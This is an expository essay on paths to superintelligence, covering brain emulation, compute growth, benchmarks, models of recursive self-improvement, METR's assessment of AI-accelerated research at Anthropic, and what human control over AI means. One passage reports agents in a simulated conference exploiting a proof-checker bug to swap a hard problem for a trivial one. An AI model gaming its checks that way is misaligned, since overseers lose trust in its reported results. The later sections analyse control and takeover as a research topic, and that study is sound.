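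Copying looks more promising in the near term. A mathematician takes decades to train, but a second copy of an emulated one would be ready as soon as there was hardware to run it. A million H100-class chips could run 50 copies at five times human speed, which would produce 250 years of thinking per year. DeepMind's yardstick for artificial superintelligence amounts to 300,000 years of thought, which would take the 50 copies 1,200 years. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the same money would buy enough of it to finish in just over a year.

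However, more hours of thought do not guarantee more results. Fifty copies of one person would start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. They would need to specialise in different subjects to match a varied group of experts, which would require the ability to learn.

### Dates for a human emulation

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later, possibly as late as the end of the century.

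He doubts that AI will shorten this schedule as much as its recent progress might suggest. AI has already made tracing much cheaper, but tissue still takes time to preserve, swell and stain, and each stage has to work before the next can begin. More money might help. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of anyone in particular. An emulation with one person's memories and character would be even harder to make, and he gives no date for it.

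## Artificial systems: from present models to superintelligence

AI developers don't have to copy a brain, so they avoid the scanning and biology problems that hold back emulation, and have progressed much faster than emulation researchers. By late 2026 the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, and AI had settled several well-known open problems in mathematics. The same models still did worse than people at some work whose quality is hard to check.

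Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They are much less certain how far or how quickly it will advance.

### What software can do that brains cannot

Software has some advantages in speed and capacity. A language model can process several books in seconds, and with more chips it can run faster or work through many lines of reasoning at once. It can also hold far more in working memory than a person, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet.

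Software can also move to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps without stopping. Its owners can make exact copies, as with an emulation. The copies can also pool their learning, because training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a model. If a thousand identical copies practise on different tasks, software can average their adjustments and pass the result to all of them, whereas human colleagues have to explain things to one another.

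All these advantages grow as computers improve. People benefit from better computers too, but less, because their brains stay the same.

Digital machines also have disadvantages. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700, and analogue hardware might in principle use much less energy than digital chips. Digital systems also have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. Neil Lawrence has suggested that people have to form compact ideas about the world and each other because they communicate so slowly, and that a machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data may never need such ideas, and so may not develop them. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our ideas anyway, though perhaps not the ability to form new ones.

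### Tenfold growth in effective compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same computation:

$$1.5\times2.5\times3=11.25\approx10\text{ times a year}$$

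Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Some researchers put the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year instead of 3, which raises total growth to 22.5 times a year. After three years, effective compute would have grown 1,000-fold at the lower rate and about 11,000-fold at the higher one.

Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending stops growing. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

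In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's view fits the higher estimate of algorithmic progress better, because on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for 58% of the growth if they improve sixfold a year, but only 45% if they improve threefold.

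"Algorithms" here includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below DeepMind's figure of 3. But their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and some improvements may only help large models.

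### Why more compute does not mean equally more ability

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Loss tends to fall with compute $C$ roughly as a power law:

$$L(C)=L_{\infty}+a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $L_{\infty}$ is the loss that would remain however much compute developers used, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to past results. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove only 11% of the loss above $L_{\infty}$. Halving the loss above $L_{\infty}$ would take about a million times as much compute, or six years of growth at tenfold per year.

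Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Loss does not capture this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
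| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores 12 points below o3.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability, including this index, has equal steps as the Celsius scale does. Nobody can say whether going from 127 to 137 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 137 to 147. So there is no good way to measure how much more intelligent a system becomes when its effective compute grows tenfold.

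### Larger models, new designs and groups of agents

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all advance at once. Scaling is the most predictable. Developers increase model size, training data and compute together, since a large model trained on too little data wastes much of its capacity. They can also use more compute when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or try several approaches.

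In an October 2026 contest, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems in mathematics, and thirty experts graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra with far more compute, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil therefore cost about 52 times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems, though $1,888 is still cheap for nine research problems.

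Another pathway is to change the design. Developers today mostly freeze a model's internal numbers once training ends, but researchers are trying to let models keep learning without overwriting what they already know. They also want models to handle much longer texts. A standard transformer, the design behind current language models, compares every piece of text with every other piece, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. In some newer designs, the work only doubles. Other researchers are building models that predict the consequences of actions, which would help with planning. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that current methods need additions of this kind to reach human level. More radical changes, such as hardware that computes with brain-like pulses, might bring larger gains, but nobody can forecast when.

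The collective pathway could work even if no single system got past human level. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run might grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand systems would become about 16 million in three years. These agents could trade services in a market, or a single director could read and answer every agent's reports, which no human chief executive of a large company can do. It is still unknown whether a crowd of near-identical agents would gain as much from working together as a team of different specialists.

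Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

Groups of AI agents can go wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

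The fourth pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found early signs of it.

### What models could do by late 2026

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and give the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

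That is roughly tenfold a year, about as fast as DeepMind estimates effective compute is growing. The match doesn't mean much, because a task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard.

AI has improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. 新浪网's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that the model also solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and that the test's owner, Epoch AI, declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. That access can't explain the result,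 because a model that scores 98% fails only about one problem and so must have solved nearly all the problems outside those 28.

Those problems had known answers, but AI has also solved open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain equations can be reversed. He had found the counterexample using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August OpenAI published results on ten more problems, with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each logical step. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

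Adamczewski and Bloom measured how often such attempts succeed, since companies announce their successes and not their failures. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, they chose 68 hard problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. Working alone, Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68, so a single $300 attempt probably understates what AI can do with more money or human help.

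### Guessing, judgement and messy work

Models have improved most where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Choosing a good research direction gives no such signal. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

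Real work tends to be less tidy than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with records of how OpenAI's and Google's own staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's records and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Scoring may explain part of the gap. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

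Models also tend to guess when they lack the information to answer. Their training text doesn't mark how certain each statement is, so they can rate a confident invention and a fact as equally plausible. First Proof deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank. One entrant, built on the Chinese model Kimi K3, still made major errors in every answer it submitted. Astra did much better, but only four of its ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

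These weaknesses matter because a system could settle famous conjectures and still fall short of superintelligence if it couldn't identify questions worth asking. The gaps may well close, as many earlier ones have, but progress on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how soon that will happen.

### Running out of data or concepts

Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade, which could limit the ability of future models. Models can generate text to train later models, but repeated training on unfiltered model output tends to make them worse. A better method is to have a model attempt a problem many times, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

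The 2026 results weaken the objection. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, around seven times as fast. A shortage of data should have slowed the improvement. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so other kinds of text may show a smaller improvement.

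Models learn concepts that people have already put into words. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new ones, because that requires a being with experiences to connect symbols to the world. He is drawing a conclusion about ability from a premise about consciousness. A thought experiment shows the argument's appeal. Genewein and colleagues think that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

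AI has discovered mathematics that people didn't know, but mostly by using concepts that people had invented. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. This is better evidence against Lerchner, because no instructions supply the concepts. However, working out the rules of a small game is a much smaller achievement than inventing the concept of force. If Lerchner is right, single systems might stay near human level in science, but large groups of them could still outperform human organisations.

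### Penrose and Searle on machine minds

The physicist Roger Penrose based his objection on Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, some true statement cannot be proved from those rules. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human understanding can't consist of following rules, and no computer can fully reproduce it. He suspected that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics that a computer couldn't simulate.

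The usual reply is that mathematicians can see that Gödel's statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules that might describe their own thinking. Penrose's objection concerns both consciousness and ability. The results of 2026 make it much less important in practice, because machines have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, without obviously needing whatever special insight mathematicians may have. The results don't refute the objection, because a proof that Lean accepts follows formal rules by definition, and Penrose never denied that computers could find such proofs.

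John Searle's objection is only about the mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system might understand even if the person inside it doesn't. Test scores can't settle this dispute, because Searle already assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he is right, a machine could direct technology better than any human without understanding anything in his sense.

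### Limits on any mind

The laws of physics would limit even a superintelligence. Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface, and in that time a 3-gigahertz processor completes 200 million cycles. A mind spread across the planet would therefore spend much of its time waiting for signals from its distant parts. Energy also limits computation, because erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, though today's chips use far more.

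Many experiments take a fixed amount of time. If researchers need to know how a drug affects patients after five years, a faster mind can design a better trial but can't shorten the wait, unless it can simulate the patients accurately enough. Building things also takes time, materials and energy.

Some things would remain unpredictable because nobody can measure the world exactly. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster. Logic also sets limits, since no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

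These limits rarely show whether a particular achievement is possible. Playing chess perfectly would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, but engines already play well enough that correspondence champions almost always draw. A superintelligence might likewise find good approximate answers to many problems it couldn't solve exactly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it.

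## The argument that AI would improve itself ever faster

In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that makes it better. If each improvement made the next one come faster, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within a few years or even months. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine.

By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at one leading company, Anthropic, and METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before. This is not yet an intelligence explosion, in which each speed-up would cause another.

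### The steps from Good to Chalmers

Good's reasoning supports one step of improvement. If people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. But the new machine might be only slightly better, and might be unable to design a better one in turn.

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010). In simplified form, his premises are:

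1. There will be AI at about human level.
2. That will lead to AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Each generation will be able to design a better one, until AI is as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
4. Nothing will stop the series early.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, decades for the second and years for the third. The first step is much easier to accept now than it was in 2010, because AI has since settled open problems in mathematics.

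The second depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers argued that they need an "extendible" method, one that further work can improve. Brain emulation might not qualify, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Training a model seems to be extendible, since developers can add computing power or find better algorithms.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Chalmers supported it with a "proportionality thesis", according to which a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs one 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth will be 117 times as capable as the original designer. But machines can keep improving forever without an explosion. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be even 22% more capable than the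 original designer.

Chalmers listed disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention as things that could falsify the fourth premise. Wanting to slow AI development may not be enough to slow it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower growth in model capabilities, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that his company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

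### A model with two exponents

A simple growth model makes the third premise more precise. Let $A$ be AI ability and $R$ the amount of research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps. If it were 1, doubling the effort would double the progress. It is probably lower, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as AI improves, and $k$ is a constant.

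Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The sign of $\lambda-\beta$ determines whether successive doublings of $A$ get faster or slower. Each doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.87 if $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.2, and 1.15 if $\lambda-\beta$ is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

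| $\lambda-\beta$ | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 10 years | 50 years |

In the first row the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

$$\frac{6}{1-0.87}\approx 46\text{ months}$$

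Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with first applying the idea to self-improving AI, in 1985. The middle row shows ordinary exponential growth. In the last row, growth never stops but keeps slowing down.

Even in the last row, $A$ grows a thousandfold in ten years, so AI could change enormously without any explosion. The size of the change depends on what $A$ measures. If $A$ is effective compute, ability might rise by much less than a thousandfold.

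The model also assumes that people no longer take part in the research. As long as AI still needs people for some essential part of the work, research effort rises more slowly than AI ability, and the feedback loop is weaker than the table suggests.

### Why real systems would leave the curve

With $\lambda-\beta$ at 0.2, the twentieth doubling would take 13 days and the fortieth about 20 hours. Training a large model today takes weeks or months. Unless researchers found a way to improve AI without long training runs, progress would fall behind this schedule well before the 46 months ended.

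Computing power is another limit. Better algorithms can get more out of the chips a company already owns, but presumably only up to a point. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles of this kind to bend the curve into an S shape long before growth becomes infinite. Nobody knows where the bend would come. A loop that stalled after two doublings would produce AI four times as capable, by whatever measure $A$ uses, while one that stalled after twenty would produce AI about a million times as capable.

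The researcher Tom Davidson and his colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, which is the fastest, AI improves only software. In the second, it also designs better chips, which factories must then make. In the third, it also automates chip production, which means building factories, power stations and robots. Physical work makes the second and third loops slower to start, but they can go further because they add computing power.

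### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the third premise is an extraordinary claim with little evidence. Growth has to keep accelerating through many doublings to make machines far more intelligent than people, and a few years of rapid progress don't show that it will.

His main reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

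Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that ideas get harder. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they ask whether ability doubles before the effort needed for further progress does. Thorstad's own example passes this test. Over about forty years the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Because progress stayed steady, four doublings of effort must have offset twenty doublings' worth of added difficulty:

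$$4\lambda\approx20\beta,\quad\text{so}\quad\beta\approx0.2\,\lambda$$

That makes $\lambda-\beta$ clearly positive. If chips had done their own research, with effort rising in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated.

Eth and Davidson concluded that the returns may well be high enough for AI software too, though plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Researchers' computing power was growing fast while they improved the software, and some of their success probably came from that growth. In a loop that improved only software, computing power would stay fixed, so the returns might be lower than in the historical data.

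Thorstad's second objection is that bottlenecks limit how much faster research can go. If 30% of a research project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would finish it only 3.3 times as fast. Defenders of the argument reply that the 30% isn't fixed. Better researchers can test an idea on a smaller model, find a mistake before the experiment starts, or skip an experiment whose result they can predict. How far this can go is an empirical question, and nobody has observed it over many doublings.

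He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements, for example in chess ratings. This makes each doubling worth less, but it doesn't determine whether the doublings come faster. If every doubling added the same amount to a rating, and each took 0.87 times as long as the last, the rating would still rise at an increasing rate.

When Thorstad wrote, nearly all the evidence came from research done by people. Leading companies have since used AI more in their research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop on the subject. Some experts see this growth as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

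### How much faster Anthropic's research became

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had gained points on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

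The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, and that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the unreleased models make it hard to explain the trend as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, although the public models alone would fit that explanation.

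METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. That material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Mowshowitz lists, as one of the central conclusions, that METR saw no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

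Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through better software and more training compute, and faster researchers speed up only the software. If software supplies a share $s$ of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then to double the total, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

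$$1+\frac{1}{s}$$

The factor is 2.7 if software accounts for 58% of the growth, and 3.2 if it accounts for 45%. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires researchers' work to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that a 10-fold speed-up is needed at present. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

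The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but both are uncertain. When an earlier survey suggested that a model had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised the questions of what the survey had asked and how long people had spent answering. Another estimate is based on code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity. He assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

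A doubled pace of research could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain. AI might, for example, take over nearly all the coding, make research twice as fast, and then run into work it can't do. Cotra's point about easy ideas counts somewhat against the one-off explanation, because a fixed amount of help would not sustain the new pace for long. A second rise in the pace, caused by AI and without faster growth in computing power, would be better evidence of an explosion.

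### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than extra compute.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a document for investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that statement with one from the day before, in the technical description of Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. There, Anthropic said it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because Anthropic based the investor statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models.

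Cotra thought METR's figures showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Anthropic knows more about its own research than any outsider, so its expectation deserves some weight. But it is a forecast, and the threshold requires only that progress has doubled. A company could meet that threshold with $\lambda-\beta$ below zero if automation gave research a large boost that later faded.

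### TasteVal and the supply of experiments

If experiments limit how fast AI improves, an AI that chose them better would ease that limit. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip or last up to 120 hours in all. The study compared the models with 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, counting only the best human attempt at each.

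The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing power to reach the same score. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In Cotra's simple model, where experiments and labour matter equally, making each experiment worth 2.3 times as much would speed up software progress by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5.

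This is the most direct evidence that a fixed supply of experiments would not soon halt the loop. The efficiency of the leading models has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Progress was less dramatic when measured by final scores, with the leading models doubling their performance every 14.6 months at a steady pace. Models seem to need much less computing power to reach a good result, but they don't seem to be reaching better results any faster than before. Needing fewer experiments speeds up research only if there are more good results to find.

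The test also supplied the problems, and deciding what to work on is a separate skill. Models did badly when METR asked them to invent useful new tests of AI. Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Only about three experts attempted each problem, so the best human attempt may be well below what a leading researcher could do.

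### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In August 2026 its forecasts had barely moved, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). METR then published its assessment, and five days later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the forecast dates forward sharply.

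They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define as AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even the most aggressive of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.

Their main reason is METR's estimate. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the change, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They then tried several ways of projecting the date.

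| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
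| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly closely, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence, because several use figures from Anthropic or METR's reading of them. If the 1.7 is too high, several of the dates will be too early. The last row has a further weakness because Lifland and colleagues kept only the rare runs of a model that had failed to predict the present, and they had not worked out why it failed. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

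Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who study the subject closely had underestimated the pace, which is a reason both to take earlier dates seriously and to expect large errors in the new forecasts.

The first three methods in the table reach 2027 or 2028 by extending recent trends, without assuming any further acceleration from automation, so those dates could be right even without an intelligence explosion. An explosion would matter more for what happens afterward. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which in most of their projections leaves at most a year after the first superhuman researcher appears. To get there that quickly, the automated researchers would have to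 make progress much faster than the people they replaced, with little time to build new chip factories.

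## What control means and which minds are non-human

An AI that outperformed every human expert would not automatically control anything, because people could still own it, give it orders and switch it off. Alan Turing nevertheless argued in *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk, that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". In a radio broadcast the same year, he considered keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

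The ability to turn off the power is only one kind of control, and people could keep it while losing others. It is also unclear which minds would count as non-human if they took control. An emulated person, for example, would run on a computer but remember a human childhood, and so could be considered either human or non-human.

### Orders, corrections and long-run direction

One form of control over a system is giving it orders, and another is being able to correct or stop it when it doesn't follow them. People steer technology in the long run if their decisions determine which technologies the world builds and what it uses them for.

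Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A correspondence chess champion who plays the engine's moves has handed over most of the decisions but can overrule the engine at any time. A safety inspector may be able to shut a factory but not decide what it makes. A government might be able to stop any AI system on its territory and still have little influence over how AI develops, because it would fear falling behind rivals that kept their systems running.

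The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in American defence and intelligence work, uses separate terms for some aspects of control. The "chain of command" is the line of people who exercise authority. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor and correct a system, and "steerability" is the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives. None of them covers the direction of technology as a whole.

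People have never fully controlled the direction of technology. Governments have sometimes steered it together, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But nobody decided what the internet would become, and armies and companies often adopt a technology mainly because their rivals have it. Anyone who claims that control has passed to machines should compare the new situation with this record of partial control, not with an ideal in which humanity chooses its technology together.

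### The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal control is the legal right to direct a system, while effective control is the ability to steer, correct or stop it. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks formally ruled their kingdom, but their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, commanded the army and ran the government. By the time one of these mayors, Pepin, deposed King Childeric III in 751, the kings had lacked effective control for decades.

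Suppose a military AI recommends 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, and each needs the approval of a single officer, who has about 29 seconds per target. The officer formally makes every decision, but the control is effective only if the officer can spot a bad recommendation in that time. An officer who judged targets no better than people judged the fake hotel reviews could reject some, but often the wrong ones. The officer might still be able to halt the whole system, which would be a cruder kind of effective control.

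Control also depends on what would happen if a system were stopped. If hospitals, payments and the power grid all ran on one AI, a government could keep both the right and the means to switch it off, yet be unable to bear the consequences of doing so.

### Losing control suddenly or slowly

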